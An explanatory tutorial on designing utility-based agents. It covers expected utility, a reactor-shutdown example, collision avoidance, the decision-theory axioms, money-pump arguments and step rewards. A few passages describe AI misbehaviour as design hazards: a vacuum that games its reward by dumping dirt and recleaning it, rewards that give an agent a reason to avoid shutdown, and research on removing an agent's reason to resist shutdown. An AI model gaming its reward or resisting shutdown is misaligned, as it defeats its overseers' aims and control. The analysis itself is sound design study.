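# Designing a utility-based agent: ranking outcomes, trading them off and acting on safety signals

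## What a utility-based agent is and when to build one

A utility-based agent is a program or machine that scores the possible results of each action open to it, averages those scores, weighted by how likely each result is, and takes the action with the highest average. The score of a result is its *utility*, and the rule that assigns the scores is the agent's *utility function*. Frank Ramsey in 1931, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, worked out the mathematics as a theory of rational choice. Computer scientists later adopted it as a design for machines that must act without knowing exactly what will happen. Such an agent is worth building when its goals conflict or when no action is sure to work, but in other cases a simple rule may do the same job.

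### The basic terms

Suppose an agent checks a chemical reactor at regular intervals and each time either lets the batch continue or shuts the reactor down. At 0.1% of checks, a runaway reaction is producing heat faster than the cooling system can remove it, and the vessel will explode if the agent lets the batch continue. The agent cannot see the reaction itself, but it has a sensor that reads high in 95% of runaways and 2% of safe checks.

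A *state* is a full description of the environment at one moment, whether or not the agent can see it. A full description of a real reactor would include temperatures, pressures and valve positions, but here only two states matter, "safe" and "runaway". A *history* is the sequence of states and actions from start to finish, such as forty safe checks and then a finished batch. An *outcome* is whatever the utility function scores, which may be a state or a history. The reactor's three outcomes are a normal batch, an explosion, and a shutdown with the batch lost. The agent's *belief* is the set of probabilities it assigns to the states it might be in. Before any sensor reading, it assigns 99.9% to safe and 0.1% to runaway.

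Because the agent does not know the state, choosing an action usually means choosing a *lottery*, a set of outcomes, each with a probability. Continuing gives a 99.9% chance of a normal batch and a 0.1% chance of an explosion. The utility function assigns each outcome a number, and better outcomes get higher numbers. Here the normal batch gets 100, the shutdown 99 and the explosion 0.

That 99 has an exact meaning on the scale used in *One-Off Decisions*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's AI textbook (2023), where the best outcome is 100 and the worst is 0. An outcome has a utility of 35 if the agent is indifferent between getting it for certain and a lottery with a 35% chance of the best outcome and a 65% chance of the worst. Valuing a shutdown at 99 therefore means being willing to take a 1% risk of an explosion to save one batch. Few plant owners would say they would take that risk, and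 a realistic figure would be much closer to 100; the example uses round numbers to make the arithmetic easy to follow. Such utilities exist only if the preferences behind them meet certain conditions. *Preferences and Utility*, from an earlier edition of the same textbook, lists six.

The *expected utility* of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A decision with two actions and two hidden states fits in a small table.

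| Action | Reactor is safe (99.9%) | Runaway under way (0.1%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 100 (normal batch) | 0 (explosion) | 99.9 |
| Shut down | 99 (batch lost) | 99 (batch lost) | 99 |

The sum for continuing is 0.999 × 100 + 0.001 × 0 = 99.9. Shutting down gives 99 in either state, assuming a shutdown always stops a runaway. An agent that knows only the 0.1% probability of a runaway therefore continues, and if it did so at every check, it would destroy a reactor about once in a thousand checks. The sensor is meant to improve on that. A *policy* is a rule for what the agent does in each situation, such as "shut down on a high reading, otherwise continue".

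### Reflex, goal-based and utility-based agents

The usual classification of agents sorts programs by the information they use to choose actions. It comes from *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (2010).

A simple reflex agent responds only to its current input, using "if this, then that" rules. On the reactor, the rule might be to shut down whenever the sensor reads high. Such agents fail when the current input omits something important. Russell and Norvig give the example of an automated taxi that brakes when the car in front shows its brake lights. On some older cars, a single video frame is not enough to distinguish brake lights from ordinary taillights, so the taxi either brakes all the time or never does. A model-based reflex agent still acts by fixed rules, but it avoids this problem by keeping track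 of what it cannot currently see. The taxi only needs to store the previous frame to detect two red lights coming on together.

A goal-based agent has a description of the situation it should bring about and a model of what its actions do, and it searches for a sequence of actions that leads to that situation. This makes it easier to change than a reflex agent. If it starts to rain, a goal-based taxi revises its estimate of how well the brakes work, and all the behavior that depends on braking changes too, whereas a programmer would have to rewrite a reflex taxi's rules one by one. But a goal only separates situations that meet it from those that don't. Many routes get the passenger to the destination, and the goal alone gives the agent no reason to prefer a quicker or safer one.

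A utility-based agent ranks outcomes on a scale instead of sorting them into two classes. (Any of these agents can also learn, improving its parts with experience.) Russell and Norvig describe two kinds of cases where goals are inadequate but a scale still allows a rational choice.

One reason to build a utility-based agent is that goals can conflict. The reactor's owner wants the batch finished and the vessel intact, but during a runaway the agent can secure only the vessel. A planner told to achieve both finds no plan that works. Lecture slides from the University of Waterloo's *Introduction to Decision Making* give the example of a household robot sent for coffee when the machine is broken. The robot reports that it has no plan. One fix is to give it a ranking, with coffee above tea, tea above water and water above nothing. But the slides add that the robot could also wait 45 minutes for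 someone to mend the machine. The ranking can't determine whether tea now is better than coffee later, because that also depends on how much the delay matters compared with the difference between the drinks.

The other case is uncertainty, where no action guarantees the reactor's owner both a batch and an intact vessel. Continuing delivers both with a probability of 99.9%, while shutting down protects the vessel for certain but gives up the batch. To choose, the agent needs to know how far apart the outcomes are in utility, as well as their order. If the utility of shutting down rises from 99 to 99.95, the order of the three outcomes stays the same, but the best action changes because 99.95 is more than the 99.9 for continuing. *Utilities and rationality*, a set of 2025 course slides from the University of Central Florida, makes the same distinction between a program that prepares for the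 worst case, which needs only the order of the outcomes, and one that takes averages, which needs numbers it can meaningfully add.

Conflicting goals and uncertain outcomes usually occur together. In the main example of *One-Off Decisions*, a delivery robot can take a short route with a 20% chance of falling down the stairs or a long one with a 1% chance, and it can wear pads that soften a fall but slow it down. The robot has to trade off speed, weight and damage, and whether it falls is partly luck. Poole and Mackworth give each of the eight possible results a utility, from 0 for an unpadded fall on the long route to 100 for a quick, unpadded trip without a fall. The short route with pads has the highest expected utility, at 83, compared with 80.6 for the short route without pads, 79.2 for the long route without pads and 74.55 for the long route with them. Under the best plan, then, the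 robot falls on an average of one trip in five. This result depends on giving a padded fall on the short route a utility of 35, so a designer who finds that many falls unacceptable has to revise the utilities.

### The agent's loop

A utility-based agent in operation goes round the same steps at every check.

1. It observes. The reactor's sensor reads either high or normal.
2. It updates its belief. A high reading is far more common in a runaway than in a safe reactor, so it raises the probability of a runaway.
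3. It predicts the outcomes of each action. For every state it might be in, it works out what continuing would lead to and what shutting down would lead to, which gives one lottery per action.
4. It scores the lotteries by averaging the utilities, as in the table above but with the updated belief in place of the 0.1%.
5. It acts on the highest score and waits for the next reading.

*Making Complex Decisions*, a later chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook, gives the second step as a formula. If the agent held belief *b*, took action *a* and then received reading *e*, its new probability for a state *s′* is

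b′(s′) = α · P(e | s′) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s).

The sum on the right runs over every state *s* the reactor might have been in, and multiplies the old probability of that state by the chance that the action took the reactor from there to *s′*. P(e | s′) is the chance of getting this reading in the new state. The factor α rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Steps three and four then amount to computing, for each action,

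EU(a) = Σₛ b(s) · U(a, s),

where U(a, s) is the utility of the outcome that action *a* produces in state *s*.

The second formula does not include the true state. According to the chapter, the best action depends only on the agent's belief, which is all the agent has to act on. Two reactors with the same readings and the same past should therefore get the same treatment, even if one is about to explode. An agent that kept a reactor running when it assigned danger a low probability may have chosen correctly, even if the reactor was then lost. To judge the design, an investigator has to check whether the agent's probabilities and utilities were sound.

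The loop is simple to state but can take a great deal of computation to run. The reactor table treats each check as a separate decision, but an agent that plans ahead must consider what it would do after each possible reading, then after each reading that could follow, and so on. For a world with two states, two actions and two possible readings, the same size as the reactor, *Making Complex Decisions* counts 2²⁵⁵ different eight-step plans. In the chapter's example, only 144 of these are ever the best choice, but the algorithm has to identify them. Practical systems look only a few steps ahead, use approximations, or do the heavy computation before the agent goes into service.

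### Where designers write utilities down

Engineers have built aircraft collision avoidance systems both with rules and with utilities, which allows an unusually clear comparison. The older system, TCAS, which regulators require on large commercial aircraft worldwide, projects the paths of nearby aircraft in straight lines and applies many hand-written rules to decide when to tell the pilot to climb or descend. Its successor, ACAS X, starts from a cost function, which is a utility function with the sign reversed. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable Operational Performance* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes how it works. The designers assign costs to near-collisions, to issuing an alert, and to reversing an alert already given to the pilot. A computer calculates in advance which advisory has the lowest expected cost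 in each situation and stores the answers in a table. In flight, the system represents its belief as a weighted set of possible positions and speeds, and consults the table once a second.

In simulations of millions of encounters, near-collisions happened 3.6% as often with TCAS as with no system, and 1.48% as often with ACAS X. ACAS X also issued 28% fewer of the alerts that force a pilot to change altitude. The developers ran these simulations themselves, but both systems faced identical encounters. The first three versions of ACAS X gave fewer alerts than TCAS overall but more disruptive ones, so the team raised the penalty for alerting and added another that grew with the difference between the advised climb or descent and what the aircraft was already doing. Nine rounds of such tuning took fifteen months, while the most recent revision of TCAS had taken nearly six years with only a few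 changes to its rules.

European rules have allowed ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, as an alternative to the older system since March 2025, according to Aviacionline's *EU Updates Air Transport Regulations to Allow Advanced Collision Avoidance Systems*. In the United States, a proposed law would press the aviation authority to plan for wide adoption, FlightGlobal reported a year after the 2025 collision over the Potomac.

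Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, also starts from explicit numbers. The designer specifies a *reward*, a number given at each step, and the sum of the rewards over a history serves as that history's utility. The survey *Graphs Meet AI Agents* (2025) describes a carefully designed reward function as guiding such an agent toward suitable decisions. The rewards are used during training, and the finished agent often contains only the learned policy.

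Agents built on large language models usually have no written utility function. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), another survey, describes them as using a pretrained model as a general-purpose controller in place of hand-coded rules or narrowly defined rewards, so the designer works on prompts, tools and the coordination of steps. *A Baseline Assessment for the Agentic Web Technology Stack* (de Santana and Cortiz, 2026) classifies them as often goal-based in Russell and Norvig's scheme when no learning is involved, because someone gives the agent a task in words and it plans how to complete it. The line between these agents and those trained on rewards is blurring, since developers now use reinforcement learning to train the language models themselves. Even then, the reward is part of the training process, and experiments are needed to find out whether the resulting model acts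 as if it had utilities. A designer who wants such an agent to trade speed against safety at a particular rate cannot look up the rate it uses now.

### When a fixed rule is the better design

A rational agent does not need to contain a utility function. Russell and Norvig give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. The robot cleans the square it is on if that square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other. Under their assumptions, no agent could do better than this robot, even though its program does not score anything.

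The reactor, as described so far, is a case of this kind. An agent using the full calculation shuts down on a high reading and continues on a normal one. A single line of code does the same, and an engineer can check it by reading it. The calculation is still worth doing once, at the design stage, because it shows what the rule depends on. If the sensor gave false alarms on 10% of safe checks instead of 2%, continuing would score slightly higher than shutting down even after a high reading, so the rule would be wrong by the designer's own numbers.

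Rules become hard to manage as the cases multiply. The University of Central Florida slides illustrate this with a rule to buy milk unless there is milk already, it is two in the morning, or there is a hurricane. It is also difficult to prove that a long list of rules leads to good results. A utility function covers cases that nobody listed. But unlike a mistaken rule, which goes wrong in the situations it covers, a mistaken utility function leads the agent to search for ways to profit from the mistake. For example, a vacuum cleaner that earns points for the amount of dirt it picks up can score highly by dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again. Designers should therefore write rules when they are surer of the right behavior than of the right utilities.

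ACAS X falls between the two designs because its engineers use utilities to compute a policy on the ground, and the aircraft carries the resulting table. They can test the exact table that will fly, but nobody could verify it by reading it, as one can with a one-line rule. A one-line rule is enough for a reactor with one sensor and one kind of batch. If there is also a second sensor that sometimes disagrees with the first, batches that differ in value, and the option of paying for a laboratory test before deciding, there are soon too many combinations for an engineer to cover with handwritten rules.

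## Checking that preferences can be put on one scale

A designer who writes a utility function assumes that the preferences behind it fit on a single scale, but sometimes they don't. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that expected utility can represent a set of preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy four axioms. Checking the axioms at the start takes less work than discovering later that the utilities contradict each other.

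The preferences here are those of the reactor's owner, and they compare lotteries. A certain outcome counts as a lottery with a probability of 1. Let N be a normal batch, S a shutdown that loses the batch, and E an explosion. X ≻ Y means the owner prefers X to Y, and X ≽ Y means the owner finds X at least as good as Y. If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ X, the owner is indifferent between them, written X ~ Y. The lottery pX + (1 − p)Z gives X with probability p and Z otherwise.

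### The four axioms

The statements below follow Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay that disputes what many writers have concluded from them.

- Completeness: for any lotteries X and Y, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. The owner can compare any two prospects, such as a certain shutdown and a 0.5% risk of an explosion, and either prefers one or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z. An owner who prefers a normal batch to a lost one, and a lost batch to an explosion, also prefers a normal batch to an explosion.
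- Continuity: if X ≻ Y and Y ≻ Z, there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y and Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z. Some risk of an explosion is small enough for the owner to accept in order to save a batch, and some risk is too large.
- Independence: if X ≻ Y and 0 < p < 1, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z. Suppose the owner would rather continue at a 0.1% risk than shut down, and then hears of a 10% chance that a power cut will stop the reactor either way. The news must not reverse the preference.

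When all four hold, there is a function u such that X ≽ Y exactly when the expected utility of X is at least that of Y. The owner doesn't need to think in numbers. As *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* explains, the theorem only shows that someone whose preferences meet the constraints can be described as if they had numerical desires.

### Where the 99 comes from

With the explosion at 0 and the normal batch at 100, the designer finds the shutdown's number by asking the owner to compare a certain shutdown with a lottery that gives a normal batch with probability p and an explosion otherwise. At p = 1 the owner takes the lottery, and at p = 0 the owner takes the shutdown. Independence makes the lottery more attractive as p rises, so there is only one switch. Continuity guarantees that at some point in between the two are equally good. This owner is indifferent at p = 0.99, a 1%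 chance of an explosion, so

u(S) = 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 0 = 99.

Independence also explains why averaging is the right way to score a lottery. For example, a lottery might give equal chances of a normal batch and a shutdown. The owner finds a shutdown exactly as good as a 99% chance of a normal batch and a 1% chance of an explosion, so the designer can replace the shutdown with that gamble. The lottery then gives a 99.5% chance of a normal batch and a 0.5% chance of an explosion, which scores 99.5, the average of 100 and 99. The same substitution reduces any lottery over the three outcomes to some chance of a normal batch and an explosion otherwise, and the owner prefers the lottery with the highest chance of a normal batch.

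The choice of 0 and 100 was arbitrary. A designer can replace every utility u with a·u + b, for any positive a and any b, without changing the agent's decisions. Multiplying by 10 and subtracting 1,000 puts the normal batch at 0, the shutdown at −10 and the explosion at −1,000. Continuing without a sensor reading then has an expected utility of −1, compared with −10 for shutting down, so the agent still continues.

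Rescaling preserves the ratios between differences in utility. On both scales, the gap between a normal batch and a shutdown is one hundredth of the gap between a normal batch and an explosion, and that hundredth is the risk the owner would accept. The ratio of two utilities has no such meaning, so nobody can say that one outcome is "twice as good" as another. The earlier change from 99 to 99.95 was not a rescaling, because it cut the accepted risk from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2,000. Adding 500 to every utility changes the absolute values without affecting any choice, so the University of Central Florida slides are imprecise in stating that "absolute values" matter once an agent takes averages.

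The choice of scale matters when designers add a term later. A penalty of 5 for waking the night engineer equals a 5% chance of losing the reactor on the 0-to-100 scale, but a 0.5% chance on the scale that runs down to −1,000.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. In 1954 Leonard Savage showed how to derive them from preferences too, using choices between acts whose results depend on an unknown state. Suppose the owner can bet either that the next batch will run away or that a ticket drawn from a drum of a thousand will be the only marked one, with the same prize for either bet. If the owner is indifferent between the bets, the owner's probability of a runaway is 0.1%. Under Savage's axioms, all such choices fit one set of probabilities and one utility function.

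People's choices do not always fit one set of probabilities. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) describes a case devised by Daniel Ellsberg, in which an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests that they put the chance of black below one third. Yet they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests that they put it above one third. A plant owner may treat a new sensor in the same way, avoiding any bet that depends on its unknown failure rate, whether the bet is that the sensor will fail or that it will work.

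### What the designer sees when an axiom fails

Intransitive preferences can form a cycle. In Gustafsson's example, an academic in 1955 can have a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. Between neighboring ranks, the academic prefers the more prestigious job because the pay is nearly the same. But the academic prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship because it pays $1,000 more. A dean who charges $20 per swap can move the academic from full professor to assistant, then to associate, then back to full professor. This scheme, called a *money pump*, leaves the academic with the original job and $60 less.

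Suppose a reactor's owner prefers slow to medium and medium to fast because the slower setting is safer, but prefers fast to slow because it produces much more. No utility function u can represent these preferences, because it would have to satisfy u(slow) > u(medium) > u(fast) > u(slow). An agent programmed with these pairwise comparisons could keep changing the setting, wasting some heat each time.

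Preferences sometimes seem inconsistent because of how the designer described the outcomes. Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, describes someone who prefers bread to cereal when there is butter and cereal to bread when there isn't. The conflict disappears once "bread with butter available" counts as a separate option. If the reactor's owner accepts more risk on weekdays than at weekends, the designer should ask what differs, and may learn that the fire crew is off site on Sundays. But Gustafsson points out that if any difference could justify splitting an outcome in two, no pattern of choice would ever count as inconsistent. His rule is to split outcomes only where it is rational to care about the difference.

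Failures of independence are harder to notice because each choice looks sensible by itself. The best-known example is Maurice Allais's, which usually consists of two choices.

| Choice | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | $1 million for certain | 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second | 11% chance of $1 million, 89% chance of nothing | 10% chance of $5 million, 90% chance of nothing |

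Many people take the certain $1 million in the first choice and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second. If we set the utility of winning nothing to 0, the first preference implies that u($1m) > 0.10 · u($5m) + 0.89 · u($1m), which simplifies to 0.11 · u($1m) > 0.10 · u($5m). The second implies that 0.10 · u($5m) > 0.11 · u($1m). No utility function satisfies both. The only difference between the two choices is an 89% chance, shared by both options, that pays $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second.

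An owner shows this pattern if they would sacrifice some output to cut the risk of an explosion from 1% to zero, but not to cut it from 5% to 4%, although each cut is worth one point on the reactor's scale. Utilities fitted to the owner's answers about eliminating risks will then differ from utilities fitted to answers about reducing them, and the designer has to ask the owner which answers they stand by.

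Incomplete preferences are easy to mistake for indifference. Thornley's test for telling them apart is to improve one option slightly. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten one-dollar bills will prefer either pot if it gains another bill. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar. This person has a *preferential gap*, meaning they neither prefer one option nor consider the two equally good. A reactor's owner might have one between an emergency procedure that could burn a worker and another that would poison a stretch of river. If the designer records this gap as a tie and assigns equal utilities, the agent will always choose whichever procedure is made $100 cheaper.

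A record of the owner's past choices would never show the gap, because the owner had to do something in each case. *Decision Theory*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that completeness holds automatically if "preference" just means what someone chooses, but becomes doubtful if it means a considered judgment. Experiments also give some reason to doubt completeness. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, cites two by Cettolin and Riedl in which about half the participants chose in ways that standard models of rational preference do not allow.

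One way to handle a gap in the owner's preferences is to leave it in the model. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests several ways to represent such gaps, including giving utilities as intervals. Suppose the owner can say only that the acceptable risk of an explosion lies somewhere between 0.05% and 2%. The utility of a shutdown then lies between 98 and 99.95, and the utility of continuing without a reading, 99.9, falls inside that range. The agent can't rank the two options, so it can pass the decision to a person.

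Continuity fails when an owner says that no chance of an explosion, however small, is worth a batch. Suppose an explosion has utility 0, a normal batch has utility 100, and p is the probability of a normal batch rather than an explosion. The shutdown's utility must then exceed 100p for every p below 1, so it must be at least 100. But it must also be below 100, because the owner prefers a normal batch to a lost one. No number meets both conditions. A *lexicographic ordering*, in which output counts only between options that are equally safe, could express the preference. A designer should first check that the owner means it, because every batch carries some risk, and an owner who runs the reactor at all has already accepted some of that risk in exchange for output.

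### Whether a rational agent must satisfy the axioms

Many people's preferences break the axioms, so it matters whether breaking them is a mistake. The usual argument that it is a mistake relies on money pumps. If an agent knows in advance every offer it will get and still pays for something it could have kept for free, something must be wrong with its preferences.

The dean's version of the pump does not prove this, because an academic who foresees the whole sequence of swaps can escape it. At the last swap, the academic would pay to go from associate back to full professor. Accepting the second swap therefore leads to the original job minus a fee, which the academic likes less than the assistant post. So the academic takes the first swap, refuses the second and keeps the assistant post.

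Gustafsson repairs the argument by having the dean ask for the money first. The dean offers to let the academic keep the full professorship for a small fee and make no more offers. If the academic refuses, the dean will offer the associate post, and if the academic refuses that too, the assistant post. The academic would accept the assistant post at the last step, and so would accept the associate post at the step before to avoid becoming an assistant. Refusing to pay thus leads to the associate post, which is worse than a full professorship minus a small fee. Looking ahead therefore leads the academic to pay, even though turning down all three offers would have kept the full professorship for free.

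Violations of independence lead to a similar loss. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, but prefers a lottery between B and C to the same lottery with A in place of B. It holds the lottery with B and knows that if B comes up, someone will offer to swap it for A. It would accept, which turns its lottery into the one it likes less. So it pays in advance to block the offer, when it could have planned to refuse it. Gustafsson builds a more elaborate version of this money pump against the Allais choices. For continuity, he finds only "almost" a money-pump argument.

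The argument is weakest for completeness. Suppose an agent has a preferential gap between A and B, and A⁻ is A minus a small sum. The agent may swap A for B, and then B for A⁻, without taking an option it likes less than the one it gives up. But it doesn't have to make both swaps. Gustafsson therefore designs a sequence of four offers in which the agent can take A⁻, then A minus a larger sum, then B, then B minus a small sum, and keeps A if it refuses them all.

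At the last step the agent might pick the reduced B, so a cautious agent takes the full B one step earlier. Its choice at the second step is therefore between A minus the larger sum and B. It has a gap there too, so it might choose the heavily reduced A. To rule that out, it takes A⁻ at the start, and so pays for something it already had.

Gustafsson lists ten premises for this argument. The most important is that a choice should depend only on what the agent can still get, so options it has already turned down are irrelevant. Thornley rejects that premise for artificial agents and proposes a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option already refused. An agent that has given up A for B will then decline A⁻, which is worse than A. If the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers, the policy never makes it act against a preference, and it can't be money-pumped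 for having incomplete preferences. Gustafsson considers the refused option a sunk cost, which gives the agent no reason to favor B over A⁻.

Thornley also disputes a broader claim, common in writing about AI safety, that "coherence theorems" prove any agent not maximizing expected utility will follow a plan that some other plan beats. He examines the theorems people cite and finds that none of them proves this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and Savage's theorem link axioms to a utility function without showing that violating the axioms leads to losses. Dutch book arguments show that inconsistent probabilities lead to sure losses, but they concern beliefs rather than preferences. The complete class theorem does concern beaten plans, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

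Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum objected more to the title of Thornley's post than to its logic. One said he needed a more compelling case against completeness and against other ways of deriving sure losses. The longest reply offered as a counterexample a small theorem that if an agent has a fixed price for every move between possible worlds, and never pays on balance for a round trip, then its preferences cannot form a cycle. The reply noted that the theorem assumes completeness, because the agent always has a price. Thornley answered that the theorem rules out cycles but falls well short of establishing expected utility. By the end they agreed on the mathematics but not on whether earlier writers had made an error or had only left an assumption unstated.

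Thornley also argues that without completeness, the money-pump arguments for the other axioms fail, because they assume it. This is true for the versions of transitivity and independence that the theorem needs. But Gustafsson's money pumps against cyclic preferences and the Allais choices do not assume completeness, so an agent with either fault can still be money-pumped even if its preferences are incomplete elsewhere.

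Part of the dispute becomes an engineering choice for the designer, who can give the agent a memory of what it has refused and program it to follow Thornley's policy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that Petersen (2023) developed a formal rule of this type that protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps. They add that many decision theorists ask only that preferences be "coherently extendible", meaning that someone could fill in the gaps without creating a contradiction. A designer can reasonably adopt this standard, fixing any cycles before the agent runs but leaving gaps if the agent has a safe way to act when it reaches one. Some researchers want gaps on purpose, to remove an agent's reason to resist being shut down.

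### Whether preferences capture what people value

An owner's preferences could satisfy all four axioms and still be a poor guide to what matters. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that a utility function leaves those reasons out. The 99 for a shutdown doesn't record whether the owner was thinking about the cost of the vessel or the safety of the night shift, and those considerations would lead to different preferences if the plant became fully automated. They also argue that some values have no common measure. Their example is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to one that offers material security but no political freedom.

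Li adds that what people choose can differ from what they would want if they were well informed, and that people adapt their preferences to their constraints. Operators who have learned to live with a faulty alarm may no longer mind it. Pooling the preferences of different groups can also hide disagreements. In Li's hospital example, nurses may prioritize holistic care while physicians prioritize accurate diagnosis.

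*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 widely cited papers on aligning AI with human values, published between 2016 and 2024, to measure how far AI research relies on preferences. Of these papers, 79% never defined values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87% used some form of utility maximization. The last figure partly reflects the sampling, since every paper cites one of four papers that helped establish training on human preferences, a method with utility maximization built in. The researchers agreed with each other about 85% of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences, but only 53% of the time on whether its picture of values was "thin" (bare ratings) or "thick" (set in a social context). The finding that just 3% of papers were thick therefore deserves less weight. The review shows that relying on preferences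 is widespread, but whether it is a mistake depends on the philosophical argument.

Hausman gives the best answer to that argument, though he wrote a year before Zhi-Xuan and colleagues and was replying to other critics. He holds that a preference, as economists use the word, is a *total* comparative evaluation, which covers everything the person finds relevant, including moral commitments. On his view, counting preferences therefore leaves no value out. If the owner cares about the night shift, that concern has already raised the 99. Hausman accepts that nobody has complete and transitive preferences over all possible states of the world, but he considers the assumption that they do a fair approximation when the alternatives and context are limited, as when a car buyer is choosing from a short list.

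Hausman's answer works for the ranking but is less help in explaining the reasons behind it. He says that a total evaluation may be made in ignorance or on a whim, and that the model is a very poor choice for anyone who wants to understand how people deliberate. A designer who has only the final numbers therefore can't tell how they should change when circumstances change.

In practice the two sides are closer than they seem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant that people typically trade their values off against each other within a single context, and that a local utility function can then represent their preferences. The reactor problem is very local, with three outcomes, one owner and one kind of decision, so the designer can use the 99 there. If the plant switches to a product that could release toxic gas over the neighboring town, the old number no longer applies, and the designer will have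 to ask the town's residents as well as the owner for their preferences.

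## Choosing what the utility function ranks: states or whole histories

The axioms apply to any set of outcomes, so a designer still has to decide what counts as an outcome. The reactor's three outcomes describe only how a batch ends, but the owner may also care about what happens during the batch, such as how long the vessel runs hot or how quickly the agent responds to an alarm. The designer can score the final state, score each state along the way and add up the scores, or score the whole history. A function that uses more of the history can express more preferences, but it is harder to write, and the agent has to remember more.

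### What each choice can express

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) compares chess, where only the final result matters, with gymnastics, where the whole routine does. In running a reactor, the final result and the way it is reached both matter to some extent.

| What the function scores | A preference it can express | A preference it cannot express |
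|---|---|---|
| The final state | Finish the batch with the vessel intact | Get there without overheating on the way |
| Every state along the way, added up | Spend as little time as possible above 150 °C | Acknowledge every alarm within three steps |
| The whole history | Acknowledge every alarm within three steps | Be ready for an emergency that never occurs |

How much a final-state score can express depends on what the state records. If the state includes the strength of the vessel, the function can penalize overheating that weakens the steel, but not overheating that leaves no trace in the state.

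Even a utility function over whole histories can't distinguish between two agents that produce the same histories. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) discusses a case in which two policies differ only in a state that neither ever reaches. An owner might want an agent that would shut down if the cooling pump failed. If the pump never fails in the agent's environment, that agent gets the same score as an otherwise identical one that would keep running. To tell them apart, someone has to read their policies or run them in a simulator where the pump fails.

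Nobody could write down a separate utility for every history. If each check of the reactor has two possible readings and two possible actions, forty checks allow 4⁴⁰ histories, or about 10²⁴. Designers therefore try to build a history's utility from rewards for single steps.

### When step rewards add up to a history's utility

This is always possible if each reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. Let u(h) be the utility of a history h, and let h·t be the same history with one more step t at the end. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for the new step as

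r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h).

If the utility goes from 0 to 40, then 70, then 100, the rewards are 40, 30 and 30, which add up to 100. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses the same construction, with a state that encodes the whole history so far. But the construction saves the designer no work, because the reward for each step still depends on all the steps before it.

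A *Markov* reward is much more practical because it depends only on the latest step. Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly which preferences allow one. Write t·A for the lottery A with step t placed in front of every history in it. The preferences must satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth, called temporal γ-indifference. It requires every step t to have a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for any lotteries A and B,

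1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) B ~ 1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) A.

The axiom is easiest to understand when γ(t) is 1 and t is, say, an hour of preheating. The left side is an even chance of "preheating, then A" or "B straight away", and the right side is an even chance of "preheating, then B" or "A straight away". The owner must be indifferent between the two sides, so it must not matter to them which future the preheating delays. If γ(t) is below 1, putting t first shrinks the difference in value between A and B, multiplying it by γ(t).

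The *Markov Reward Theorem* states that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r(t) and a factor γ(t) for every step such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h),

where the empty history has utility 0 and the expected value of u ranks lotteries as the owner does. The main step of the proof is short. Take a single history h as A and the empty history as B, put utilities into the fifth axiom and multiply by 1 + γ(t). The result is u(t·h) = u(t) + γ(t) · u(h), and u(t) is the reward. The team has also published the theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every line of a proof.

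The theorem is about rankings of finite histories, but an agent may run indefinitely. Bowling and colleagues therefore count one policy as at least as good as another if its histories are at least as good at every length beyond some point. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) points out that the preference between two policies may keep reversing for a long time before it settles.

A designer can multiply all the rewards by a positive number without changing the agent's preferences. Adding a constant to every reward can change them, although adding a constant to a utility function doesn't. If the designer adds 1 to the reward for every step, a batch that runs for forty steps gains 40 points, while a shutdown after five steps gains only 5, so the agent has a new reason not to shut down.

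Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reached similar results with a series of increasingly strict conditions. If the past never affects how the owner ranks possible futures, each step needs a reward and a positive multiplier on everything that follows. A stronger condition, additivity, fixes the multiplier at 1, so that a history's utility is the plain sum of its rewards. The strictest, *path-obliviousness*, requires that only the start and end states matter. If every state can be reached from some starting state, the utility of any history from state s to state s′ is then

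u = φ(s′) − φ(s),

where φ, the *potential function*, gives each state a number. It works like altitude, since a hiker's net climb depends only on where the walk starts and ends.

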